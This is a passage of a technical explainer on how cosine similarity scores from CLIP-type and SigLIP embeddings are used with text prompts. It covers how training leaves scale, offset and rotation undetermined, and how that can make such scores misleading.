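# Reading Embeddings Through Text Prompts: How Cosine Scores Mislead and How to Correct Them

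## How text prompts are used to read an embedding

An embedding is a vector, or list of several hundred numbers, that a trained model assigns to an input such as an image or a phrase. CLIP-type models put images and text in one shared space and are trained to place a picture closer to its own description than to another picture's. People can therefore inspect an image by finding the phrases whose vectors lie nearest to its own. Researchers apply the same method to single neurons inside a network and to whole datasets.

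The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It takes little computation, but it depends on more than the content of the picture and the meaning of the phrase, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better match. This matters because people use the scores to judge what a model represents, what a dataset contains and whether a caption is any good.

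### One image and three phrases

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The model has an image encoder and a text encoder. *CLIPScore* (2021), by Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, describes the common version ViT-B/32. Its image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and processes them with a twelve-layer transformer. Its text encoder is a second twelve-layer transformer. Each encoder outputs a vector of 512 numbers.

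Length normalization comes next: the software divides each vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1 and only its direction remains. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $t$ the cosine is

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|},$$

and for vectors of length 1 it equals the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. A text anchor is the embedding of a chosen word or phrase, used as a fixed point for reading other embeddings, and the cosine between an input and an anchor is the cosine score. Normalization does discard something. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the longest raw vectors in a standard collection of captioned photographs belonged to odd captions such as "I am not sure what this image is".

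The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives an example that compares a diagram of CLIP with three phrases, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The software multiplies each cosine by 100 and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the three results and divides each exponential by the sum of all three. The resulting probabilities are 0.9928, 0.0042 and 0.0030.

The cosines behind those probabilities are close together. "A diagram" is about 236 times as probable as "a dog". The natural logarithm of 236 is 5.46, and dividing by 100 gives a cosine gap of 0.055. The gap between "a diagram" and "a cat" is 0.058. Without the factor of 100, the same cosines would give probabilities of roughly 0.35, 0.33 and 0.33. The cosines cannot be recovered from the probabilities, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Cosines of 0.25, 0.195 and 0.192 would produce the published output,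 and so would 0.15, 0.095 and 0.092.

### How training sets the scores

The factor of 100 comes from training. CLIP's training data consisted of 400 million images from the web, each with its text. Training proceeds in batches: a batch of $N$ pairs yields $N \times N$ possible combinations, of which $N$ are real and the rest are mismatches. Contrastive training raises the scores of the real pairs relative to the mismatches. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the average of two halves. With $x_i$ for the normalized embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its caption, the half that runs from images to texts is

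$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

and the half that runs from texts to images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{T\to I}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}.$$

The fraction in the image-to-text half is a softmax over captions. It gives the probability that image $i$ goes with its own caption rather than with any other in the batch. In the text-to-image half, the softmax is over images for a fixed caption. The loss divides every cosine by the temperature $\tau$ before exponentiating. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the rest of the model, and in CLIP it ended at 1/100, which multiplies every cosine by 100. A low temperature lets small differences between cosines produce probabilities close to 0 or 1. The loss compares each score only with those of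 the alternative captions or images in the batch, and not with a fixed standard such as 0.3 or 0.9.

Real pairs consequently need not come anywhere near a cosine of 1. Hessel and colleagues observed values from about 0 to about 0.4 between images and captions, and never a negative one. Part of the reason is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate regions of the sphere. This separation is the modality gap, which Liang and colleagues define as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector:

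$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i.$$

For 5,000 photographs and captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the length of $\Delta$ was 0.82. Researchers still use this definition of $\Delta$; *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) applies it to medical models. They disagree about what causes the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists random initialization, the contrastive loss, mismatched training pairs, the temperature and insufficient training among the proposed explanations. Because of the gap, a cosine between an image and a phrase can't be compared directly with a cosine between two images or two phrases.

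### What people do with text anchors

The oldest use is zero-shot classification, which means labelling images without training a classifier. The user writes one phrase per category, typically "a photo of a" followed by the category's name, and picks the phrase with the highest cosine. OpenAI's second example does this for one image and the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset. "Snake" receives 65 percent, "turtle" 12 percent and "sweet pepper" 4 percent. The gap between "snake" and "turtle" corresponds to a cosine difference of about 0.017.

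A user can also hold one phrase fixed and score many images against it. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, sorted the categories of ImageNet, a large photo collection, by their average similarity to "in a tree". They also compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes, and found that scores for "indoors" were higher in ObjectNet. Medical researchers use such scores to study a different model. As a baseline, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) correlates each phrase's cosines across the test images with the probability that the model under study answers "positive".

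Other tools describe the internal parts of a network in words. CLIP-Dissect (Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, 2022) automatically describes individual neurons, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives text descriptions of directions that it extracts from CLIP's weights.

Caption grading is perhaps the use in which the score itself matters most. Earlier metrics compared a machine's caption with captions that people had written for the same picture. CLIPScore needs only the picture and the candidate caption, which the user prefixes with "A photo depicts". For an image vector $v$ and a caption vector $c$,

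$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

The factor 2.5 stretches the observed range of 0 to 0.4 to roughly 0 to 1, and the floor at zero prevents negative scores. Hessel and colleagues chose this scaling to make the scores easier to read. It does not change how captions rank, and they warn that 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32.

All these uses are attractive because a text anchor comes with a name, unlike the axes of a learned representation. Nobody can look at the 137th number in a vector and say what it measures, and, as Moayeri and colleagues put it, people struggle to digest thousands of numbers at once. Before text anchors existed, a researcher who wanted a direction for "striped" had to collect pictures with and without stripes and compute the direction from the two sets. With CLIP, the researcher can type the word instead, but typing it doesn't check that the direction responds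 to stripes. The two sets of pictures would have supplied at least some evidence that it does.

### Three ways to read a score

People who say that a score is high may mean one of three things. They may be comparing anchors for one input (this photograph scores higher with "a dog" than with "a car"), comparing inputs for one anchor (this photograph scores higher with "a dog" than that one does), or reading the number by itself (the score is 0.27, so a dog is present). Four invented scores show how these readings can lead to different conclusions.

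| | "a dog" | "a car" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Photograph of a car | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Comparing the anchors' scores for each photograph labels both photographs correctly. Searching for the best picture of a dog returns the car, since 0.27 beats 0.25. A rule that counts a score of 0.27 or more as a dog also fails, because it detects a dog in the car photograph and misses the one in the dog photograph. Both errors occur because the car photograph scores high with every phrase. This doesn't affect comparisons between phrases for the same image, but it distorts comparisons between images.

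*Winoground*, a test of whether models can tell apart captions made of the same words in a different order, builds this split into its grading. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) assembled 400 examples, each with two images and two captions, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Write $s(C,I)$ for a model's score. A model earns the text score on an example if it picks the right caption for both images:

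$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1).$$

It earns the image score if it picks the right image for both captions:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0).$$

The invented table passes the text comparison but fails the image comparison, so it also fails the group score, which requires both. *BEiTScore* (2026), a newer caption metric, still reports its results in this form. None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, including CLIP, did much better than chance, so a model can also fail either comparison simply because its vectors do not encode the distinction being tested.

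Comparing anchors for one input assumes that the phrases have the same baseline similarity to images. If "a photo of something" lies close to every image, it will sometimes outscore phrases that describe the image better. The comparison also depends on which phrases are listed. The probabilities in a softmax over three phrases always sum to 1, so the 0.9928 for "a diagram" shows only that it beat "a dog" and "a cat". A user who had left out "a diagram" would have received about 58 percent for "a dog" and 42 percent for "a cat", with no sign that a far better phrase was missing. The comparison is more reliable when the competing phrases are similar in form and one of them is true. Hessel and colleagues gave CLIPScore pairs of captions that differed in a single noun, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle", and the true caption scored higher in 87.2 percent of cases.

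Comparing different images' scores for the same prompt cancels any offset that comes from the prompt, but it assumes that the images have the same baseline score. The ranking may also reflect something that merely accompanies the concept. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, using parts of birds, buildings and everyday objects. For each part, they scored three groups of images: a class that normally has the part, with the part visible; the same class with the part absent; and another class that lacks it. The average scores for these groups, given as cosine similarity multiplied by 100, were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73 for birds, and 19.35, 19.18 and 14.82 for ImageNet objects. The averages differed clearly between classes but barely changed with the presence of the part. In 40 to 50 percent of the comparisons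 within a class, the group without the part scored higher.

Moayeri and colleagues report a more favorable result. When they used similarity to an anchor to predict 28 annotated attributes, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.8, which means that an image with the attribute outscored an image without it about four times in five. They used a different image encoder, mapped into CLIP's space, so the two results are not directly comparable. Their test also let the class vary along with the attribute, so a score that tracked only the class would do well on it. The experiment that holds the class fixed is therefore a better test of whether similarity to an anchor measures what the anchor names.

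Interpreting a cosine score by itself requires the strongest assumption, that one scale holds across phrases, images and models. This assumption fails across models. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) reports CLIPScores from ten models for the same human captions of the same MSCOCO images. The average was 0.759 with ViT-B/32, 0.639 with OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 and 0.838 with one of Apple's models. Dividing by 2.5, CLIPScore's scaling factor, gives average cosines of about 0.30, 0.26 and 0.34. A cosine of 0.27 is therefore below average for a correct caption under ViT-B/32 but above average under ViT-L/14.

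Papers still commonly interpret cosine scores against fixed values. *IPV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that protect images against misuse in video generation, accepts a prompt only if its ViT-B/32 cosine with the image reaches 0.24, and sends the rest to human reviewers. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) studies pictures that evoke a concept through things associated with it. Most of its images score between 20 and 25 with the concept word, again with cosines multiplied by 100, and the paper treats the absence of scores near 30 as confirmation that the pictures do not show the concept directly. This inference is weak because bird parts in plain view averaged under 16 in the experiment by Kazmierczak and colleagues, while 30 is typical of a full sentence that describes a whole scene. A score of 22 for a single word is therefore little evidence of whether a picture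 shows the concept directly.

Still, the bare number has some value. On a set of captions that experts had graded from 1 to 4, CLIPScore's rank correlation with the grades was 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. SPICE, an established metric that uses human reference captions, reached 44.9. Those grades cover many different images, so the score must carry some information from one image to the next. That information can improve an average over thousands of captions, but it is far too weak to show whether one photograph contains a dog.

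Three properties of embedding spaces cause many of the problems with all three readings. First, training can leave the scale of a space's axes undetermined, and the cosine then depends on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Second, the image vectors and the text vectors each form an off-centre, stretched cloud, as Levi and Gilboa found for CLIP, so part of every score depends on the positions of the clouds. Third, some phrases are hubs, which are close to a great many images regardless of what the images show. Deguchi and colleagues constructed a string of gibberish that scores higher than human captions on many photographs.

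## What training fixes in a cosine score and what it leaves free

Training fixes only the properties of the vectors that affect the training objective. If two sets of vectors do equally well on the objective but have different cosines, training favors neither set of cosines. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this happens in a standard kind of recommender system. Later papers disagree about how far the result extends. For CLIP, that depends on whether the cosine is between an image and a phrase or between two images.

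### Stretching the axes without changing the predictions

Suppose a recommender represents two films by the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a viewer by (3, 1). It predicts the viewer's interest in a film from the inner product of the viewer's vector and the film's, which is 4 for the first film and 2 for the second. The two film vectors are perpendicular, so the cosine between them is 0.

Doubling the first entry of every film vector and halving the first entry of every viewer vector changes the films to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the viewer to (1.5, 1). The inner products are still 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4 and 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, so every prediction stays the same. But the cosine between the films rises to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Rescaling the second entries this way instead lowers the cosine to −0.6.

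| | Original | First axis stretched | Second axis stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film vectors | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1, 2), (1, −2) |
| Viewer vector | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (3, 0.5) |
| Predicted interest | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Cosine between the films | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Cosines between viewer and films | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.99, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.29 |

This is rescaling freedom, which means the axes of the space can stretch or shrink without changing the model's predictions. One could call the two films unrelated, similar or opposed, and the viewing data would support each description equally well. The cosines between the viewer and the films change too. Their order stays the same here because the two film vectors have equal lengths under each stretch, but it can change when the lengths differ.

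### Two ways to train a recommender

Steck and colleagues, who work at Netflix, studied models of this type in which they could solve for the best vectors exactly. The data form a matrix $X$ with one row per user and one column for each of $p$ items. Training looks for two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with $p$ rows and $k$ columns, such that $XAB^\top$ comes close to $X$. The rows of $B$ are the item vectors and the rows of $XA$ are the user vectors. The paper compares two training objectives:

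$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|_F^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Both objectives are the error in reproducing the data plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on large values.

A stretch multiplies $A$ by a diagonal matrix $D$ and $B$ by its inverse, which leaves their product unchanged because $(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top=ADD^{-1}B^\top=AB^\top$. The objective that penalizes the product contains $A$ and $B$ only as $AB^\top$, so it has the same value for every $D$. The objective with separate penalties does depend on $D$. If $a^2$ is the sum of the squared user entries along one axis and $b^2$ is the sum of the squared item entries, stretching the user side by $d$ turns the penalty for that axis into $d^2a^2+b^2/d^2$, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Separate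 penalties therefore determine one scale for each axis. They still allow a common rotation of all users and items, which doesn't change any cosine.

The objective that leaves $D$ free corresponds to the common technique of training with random omissions from the input. Steck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this objective predicted unseen data better than the one with separate penalties. The separate penalties do select a unique scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scale gives the best semantic similarities.

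The consequences are most extreme at full rank, where $k=p$ and each vector has as many entries as there are items. The singular value decomposition writes the data as $X=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i$ and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The best product is then

$$AB^\top=V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right)V^\top.$$

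Because $D$ is free, we can assign the whole diagonal factor to either $A$ or $B$ without changing the predictions. If we assign it to $A$, then $B=V$. The rows of $V$ are also perpendicular at full rank, so $BB^\top$ is the identity matrix, and every item has cosine 1 with itself and 0 with every other item, even if the same customers buy both. If we assign it to $B$ instead, the item cosines are quite different, and the cosines between users are the same as those between the raw rows of $X$, as if there had been no training.

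To see whether lower-rank models behave similarly, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in 5 clusters. Each user preferred some clusters to others, and within a cluster some items were far more popular than others. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items, whereas the simulated items' clusters were known. They trained 50-number vectors with both objectives and plotted the cosine between every pair of items, using three different stretches for the objective that permits them. The four plots differ widely, although none of the stretches was extreme. The comparison is only visual, because the paper doesn't score how well each plot recovers the clusters.

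Steck and colleagues suggest training on the cosine itself, or comparing rows of the product $XAB^\top$, in which $D$ cancels. They also conjecture that deep networks have similar or worse problems, since different layers often have different penalties, but their proofs cover only linear models.

### Normalizing during training

CLIP is already trained on the cosine, as suggested, since its loss uses normalized vectors. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that this removes the rescaling freedom entirely, and lists CLIP among the models whose cosines are safe. The paper also argues that normalizing after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed the directions of the vectors. For example, shortening the film vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) to length 1 leaves their cosine at 0.6.

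The argument is sound in outline, but Bouhsine's proof has a gap. It concerns a model whose item vectors all have length 1 and asks whether a stretch could keep them all at that length. For an item vector with entries $b_1,\dots,b_k$ and stretch factors $s_1,\dots,s_k$, this requires

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i^2-1)\,b_i^2=0.$$

The proof does not support its conclusion that every item must have a zero entry on each axis that the stretch changes, because a positive term for one axis can cancel a negative term for another.

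The two film vectors provide a counterexample. At length 1 they are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), with cosine 0. Multiplying the first entries by 1.265 and the second entries by 0.632 gives (0.894, 0.447) and (0.894, −0.447), which still have length 1 but have cosine 0.6. Dividing the viewer vector's entries by the same factors leaves all predictions unchanged, and the proposition does not restrict the viewer vector's length. Normalization during training therefore does not fix the cosine between these two films.

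A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, since its length would grow to 1.265. What fixes the scale is the unit length together with enough vectors pointing in sufficiently different directions. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, state the exact condition. Let $M$ be any linear change of coordinates, including ones that mix the axes. A vector $x$ of length 1 keeps its length if

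$$x^\top(M^\top M-I)\,x=0.$$

The matrix in parentheses is symmetric, so in $d$ dimensions it has $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries, and each vector supplies one equation. With that many independent equations, the only solution is $M^\top M=I$, which makes $M$ a rotation or a reflection. This takes three suitable vectors in two dimensions and 131,328 in CLIP's 512 dimensions. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, far more than that, but this doesn't guarantee that enough of the equations are independent.

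Bouhsine also makes an error in a figure illustrating the problem, applying the same matrix $D$ to two item vectors and describing their inner product as unchanged. With $D=\mathrm{diag}(2,0.5)$, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their inner product goes from 0 to 3.75. The inner product between a user and an item does stay the same, because the user vector is multiplied by $D^{-1}$.

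Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, prove a version that fits CLIP more closely, in which both encoders' outputs have length 1. If the embeddings are varied enough, the only linear freedom left is to apply the same rotation or reflection to both encoders' outputs. When only one encoder is constrained, they find no general guarantee and say that the remaining freedom depends on the geometry of the trained vectors, as the film example illustrates.

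Nobody can interpret the 137th number in a CLIP vector because training leaves the rotation of the vectors free. Rotating all image and text vectors together mixes the numbers within each vector but leaves every score and the loss unchanged, as *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) also points out. A text anchor rotates along with the images, so its scores stay the same.

Gupta and colleagues tested how well a rotation relates models that different groups had trained separately, such as OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP model trained on the public LAION-400M dataset. They subtracted each model's mean vectors and fitted a rotation using only images of cats and dogs. The cosine between the two models' vectors for the same image rose from near zero to about 0.8 or 0.9. The same rotation also brought the two models' text vectors much closer together. A general linear map, which can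 stretch axes, matched the images more closely but transferred poorly to text. These results are evidence against large arbitrary stretches between the models, but cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 still leave differences that a rotation doesn't explain.

### Quantities that survive a change of coordinates

Models without a unit-length constraint have much more freedom. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to hidden layers of neural networks. If a layer outputs a vector $h$ and the next step computes $Wh$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $D$ leaves the output unchanged, because $WD^{-1}Dh=Wh$.

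Cain inserted such changes into two small trained networks. In one that recognized handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The sets of ten nearest neighbors before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union) of 0.72. Cain describes this as about 28 percent of the neighbors changing, but two lists of ten with that overlap would share between eight and nine entries, so the replaced share is closer to 16 percent. In a network for small photographs, the average cosine change was 0.05 and the neighbor overlap was similar. With a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37 percent of the images in that network got a different nearest neighbor.

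Cain concludes that researchers should either use quantities that stay the same under any such change or state which coordinates they have chosen and why. The experiments support this as a warning about what a model's predictions do not determine. They do not show how much cosines would differ between two ordinarily trained networks, because Cain inserted the stretches by hand at a single layer.

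Taken strictly, the rule would also forbid most comparisons between inputs. An invertible matrix can turn any set of linearly independent vectors into any other such set of the same size, so it can give the hidden vectors of two unrelated images almost any cosine. Comparing two hidden vectors therefore requires a choice of coordinates, whereas the inner product of a hidden vector with a row of $W$ is part of the model's computation and stays the same under every change of coordinates.

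In zero-shot classification, the phrase vectors serve as the rows of $W$, and the classifier uses the inner product between the image vector and each phrase vector.

### Which of CLIP's cosines the training determines

CLIP's loss contains the cosine between image and caption. A stretch that changed these cosines would generally change the loss, and training would tend to favor the version with the lower loss. The rescaling objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to the most common use of text anchors. The situation is different when a researcher fits a map from another model's image vectors into CLIP's space, because the fitting introduces choices of its own.

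The loss does not include cosines between two images or between two phrases. Training affects them only through the other modality. For example, two images end up close together if a low loss requires them to have similar scores with many captions. If the captions do not distinguish two images, the loss does not determine the cosine between them. If two image vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and every caption lies at (1, 0), both images score 0.8 with every caption, while the cosine between them is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Moving the second image to (0.8, 0.6) would raise that cosine to 1 without changing any score in the loss.

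Real captions vary in many directions, so training leaves less free than in this example. But visual details that people rarely write about have little influence on the loss, and they may still affect which images count as neighbors. Searching for images similar to a given one therefore needs its own test, because good results with text prompts do not show that it works.

Gupta and colleagues found that the angles between images and texts agree closely across CLIP variants. They contrast this with an unstable measure they call the unimodal kernel. However, the formula in their caption pairs an image vector from one model with an image vector from another, so an arbitrary rotation between the models would be enough to change the result. The measure's instability is therefore not evidence about the stability of image-image cosines within a model.

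### The constant that the loss leaves open

Even the cosine between an image and a phrase is not fully fixed. Add the same number $c$ to every cosine in a batch. In the half of the loss that chooses a caption for an image, the probability of the right caption becomes

$$\frac{\exp((x_i\cdot y_i+c)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp((x_i\cdot y_j+c)/\tau)}
=\frac{e^{c/\tau}\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_j\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

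and the factor $e^{c/\tau}$ cancels. It also cancels in the half that chooses an image for a caption.

One might object that vectors of length 1 can't simply add a constant to their cosines. They can come close if the space has one unused direction. Multiply every image and text vector by 0.8 and give each an extra entry of 0.6. All lengths remain 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and a cosine of $x\cdot y$ becomes

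$$0.64\,(x\cdot y)+0.36.$$

Multiplying the temperature by 0.64 undoes the shrinkage and restores the original probabilities and loss. A matching pair that had a cosine of 0.25 now has 0.52, or −0.20 if the texts receive an extra entry of −0.6 instead. If the temperature can adjust, three models with identical predictions would therefore assign these three different cosines to the same correct caption, and the loss would not favor any of these values.

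The same construction changes cosines between images. Two images whose embeddings were at a right angle now have a cosine of 0.36, whichever sign the texts receive. The theorem that two models can differ only by a rotation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that their image-text scores are equal. The loss guarantees equal scores only up to a constant, and also up to a scale factor if the temperatures differ.

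The loss constrains an offset more when it applies to only one image. Adding a constant to all of one image's scores has no effect when the model chooses among captions for that image, but it distorts the choice among images for a given caption. An offset to all of one caption's scores has the reverse effect. Training with both halves of the loss therefore discourages arbitrary offsets for individual images and captions, though a trained model may still have them.

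### What an ideal score would measure

With unlimited data and an encoder flexible enough to produce any score, one can work out what the loss aims at. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that image $x$ and text $y$ occur together as a pair in the training data, and let $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ be their separate probabilities. Define

$$r(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

A value of 1 means the pair occurs as often as expected by chance, and a value of 20 means it occurs 20 times as often.

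Gupta and colleagues give a full derivation. Take an image $x$ and $N$ candidate texts, of which one is its real partner and the others are random draws. Before looking at the texts, each position is equally likely to hold the partner. If text $y_j$ is the partner, it comes from $p(y\mid x)$ and all the others come from $p(y)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(j\text{ is the partner})=\frac{p(y_j\mid x)\prod_{i\neq j}p(y_i)}{\sum_k p(y_k\mid x)\prod_{i\neq k}p(y_i)}=\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\sum_k r(x,y_k)}.$$

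The last step divides numerator and denominator by the product of all the $p(y_i)$ and uses the fact that $p(y\mid x)/p(y)=r(x,y)$.

Write $s(x,y)$ for the cosine divided by the temperature. The model's own probability for text $j$ is $e^{s(x,y_j)}/\sum_k e^{s(x,y_k)}$, and the loss is lowest when it equals the true probability. The ratio $e^{s(x,y_j)}/e^{s(x,y_k)}$ must then equal $r(x,y_j)/r(x,y_k)$ for every two texts, which means that

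$$s(x,y)=\log r(x,y)+c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ may differ from image to image, because an image's own offset cancels in this half of the loss. The text-to-image half gives $s(x,y)=\log r(x,y)+d(y)$ by the same steps. Both hold at once only if $c(x)=d(y)$ for all images and texts, so both must equal a single constant $C$:

$$\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+C.$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of image and text. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) credits the result to van den Oord and colleagues (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2023).

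An ideal score therefore measures how strongly a phrase is associated with an image in the training data, not how probable the phrase is as a caption or whether it is true. Suppose that, for a certain photograph of a borzoi, the accompanying text is "a dog" with a probability of 2 percent and "a borzoi" with a probability of 0.02 percent, and that across the whole dataset these probabilities are 0.1 percent and 0.0001 percent. "A dog" is then 100 times as likely to accompany the photograph, but it is only 20 times as likely there as in the dataset overall, while "a borzoi" is 200 times as likely. The ratio for "a borzoi" is 10 times as large, which at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 makes its cosine score higher by 0.023.

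This may help explain why the bird-part scores that Kazmierczak and colleagues measured barely changed when the part was out of view. If people write about beaks under pictures of birds whether or not the beak is visible, an ideal model's scores would reflect that. But limits of the encoder could produce the same result, so the derivation can't establish the cause in their experiment.

A trained model can only approximate the ideal. For any collection of images and phrases, CLIP computes its table of scores from vectors of 512 numbers plus at most a constant, so the table's rank, the number of independent patterns in it, can't exceed 513. The table of true log ratios may have a much higher rank. Zhao and Li quantify this limit for models that minimize squared error. In the worst case, where all patterns in an $N$ by $N$ table matter equally, a model with $d$ dimensions misses at least a share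 $1-d/N$ of the total, or about 95 percent with 512 dimensions and 10,000 inputs. CLIP uses a different loss and real associations overlap heavily, so this figure doesn't estimate CLIP's error.

The ideal score also depends on the training data. Gupta and colleagues show that if two models are trained on different selections from the same underlying distribution, their ideal scores differ only by a constant, provided that each selection filters images and texts independently. A filter that discards pairs whose text doesn't fit the image breaks this condition, because it judges the two together. Even when the condition holds, training doesn't fix the constant, which is consistent with Deguchi and colleagues' finding that different models give the same correct captions different average cosines.

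### SigLIP's bias term

SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the competition between captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair. Its score includes a learned number $b$, the bias:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot y_j}{\tau}+b,\qquad
\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch. Adding a positive constant to every score now lowers the loss on real pairs and raises it on mismatches, so the total loss changes. Training therefore has to find the right overall level for the scores as well as the right differences between them.

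*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the ideal score for losses of this yes-or-no type. It is the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real, which combines the association between image and text with the share of real pairs in training. In a batch of $N$ images and $N$ texts, only one combination in $N$ is real, so the ideal is

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}-\log(N-1).$$

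For a batch of 32,768 pairs, the last term is about −10.4, so the model should give a pair even odds of being real only if the pair occurs 32,767 times as often as chance would predict.

Raising every cosine by 0.1 and lowering the bias $b$ by $0.1/\tau$ leaves all the scores in the SigLIP loss unchanged, so the bias does not fix the level of the cosine itself. Only the sum of the scaled cosine and the bias has a meaningful absolute level, and a user who takes the cosine alone from a SigLIP model can't interpret its level. The full score also depends on the mixture of real and mismatched pairs in a training batch, so it can't be read directly as the probability that a photograph contains a dog.

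### What discarding vector length loses

CLIP and SigLIP both reduce each vector to its direction. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025), an informal survey without new measurements, collects reasons to think that length can carry information too. In word embeddings, longer vectors may belong to more informative words. In vision models trained without labels, length has tracked how surprising an input is to the network. The survey also suggests that length can indicate certainty in CLIP.

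Levi and Gilboa found that the captions with the longest CLIP vectors were odd ones, which is at least partial evidence against reading length as confidence in the content. Length may instead flag unusual inputs.

Models also differ in how their vectors get their lengths. A recommender trained on inner products uses length in its predictions. Doubling a film's vector doubles every viewer's predicted interest, so length can represent popularity, and switching to the cosine discards that information. CLIP's loss does not depend on the vectors' original lengths, so any information in them is a by-product of how the encoder works. Some similarity measures add the two vectors' lengths to the cosine with some weight (You). For CLIP, such a measure would add a quantity that training never adjusted to fit the data.

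Normalization also limits what the model can express. Without it, the encoder could give a blurred photograph a vector one tenth as long as that of a sharp one, which would shrink all its score differences between captions to a tenth. The shorter length would indicate that the image gives little evidence about which caption belongs to it. With all vectors at length 1, the encoder can only represent this by turning the blurred photograph's vector away from the directions in which captions differ.

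## Off-centre and stretched embeddings

CLIP's loss does not fix the overall level of its cosines, so we can only find where a model's vectors lie by measuring them. They are spread unevenly around the sphere, which researchers call anisotropy. The term covers two properties that can occur separately. The average of all the vectors may lie far from the origin, which means they tend to point in a similar direction. The vectors may also vary far more along some directions than others, which stretches the cloud.

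### Measuring the offset and the stretch

The usual measure of an off-centre position is the mean pairwise cosine. It is the average cosine over all pairs in a reference set, the collection of images or texts that a researcher uses to estimate such averages. For vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of length 1 with mean $m$,

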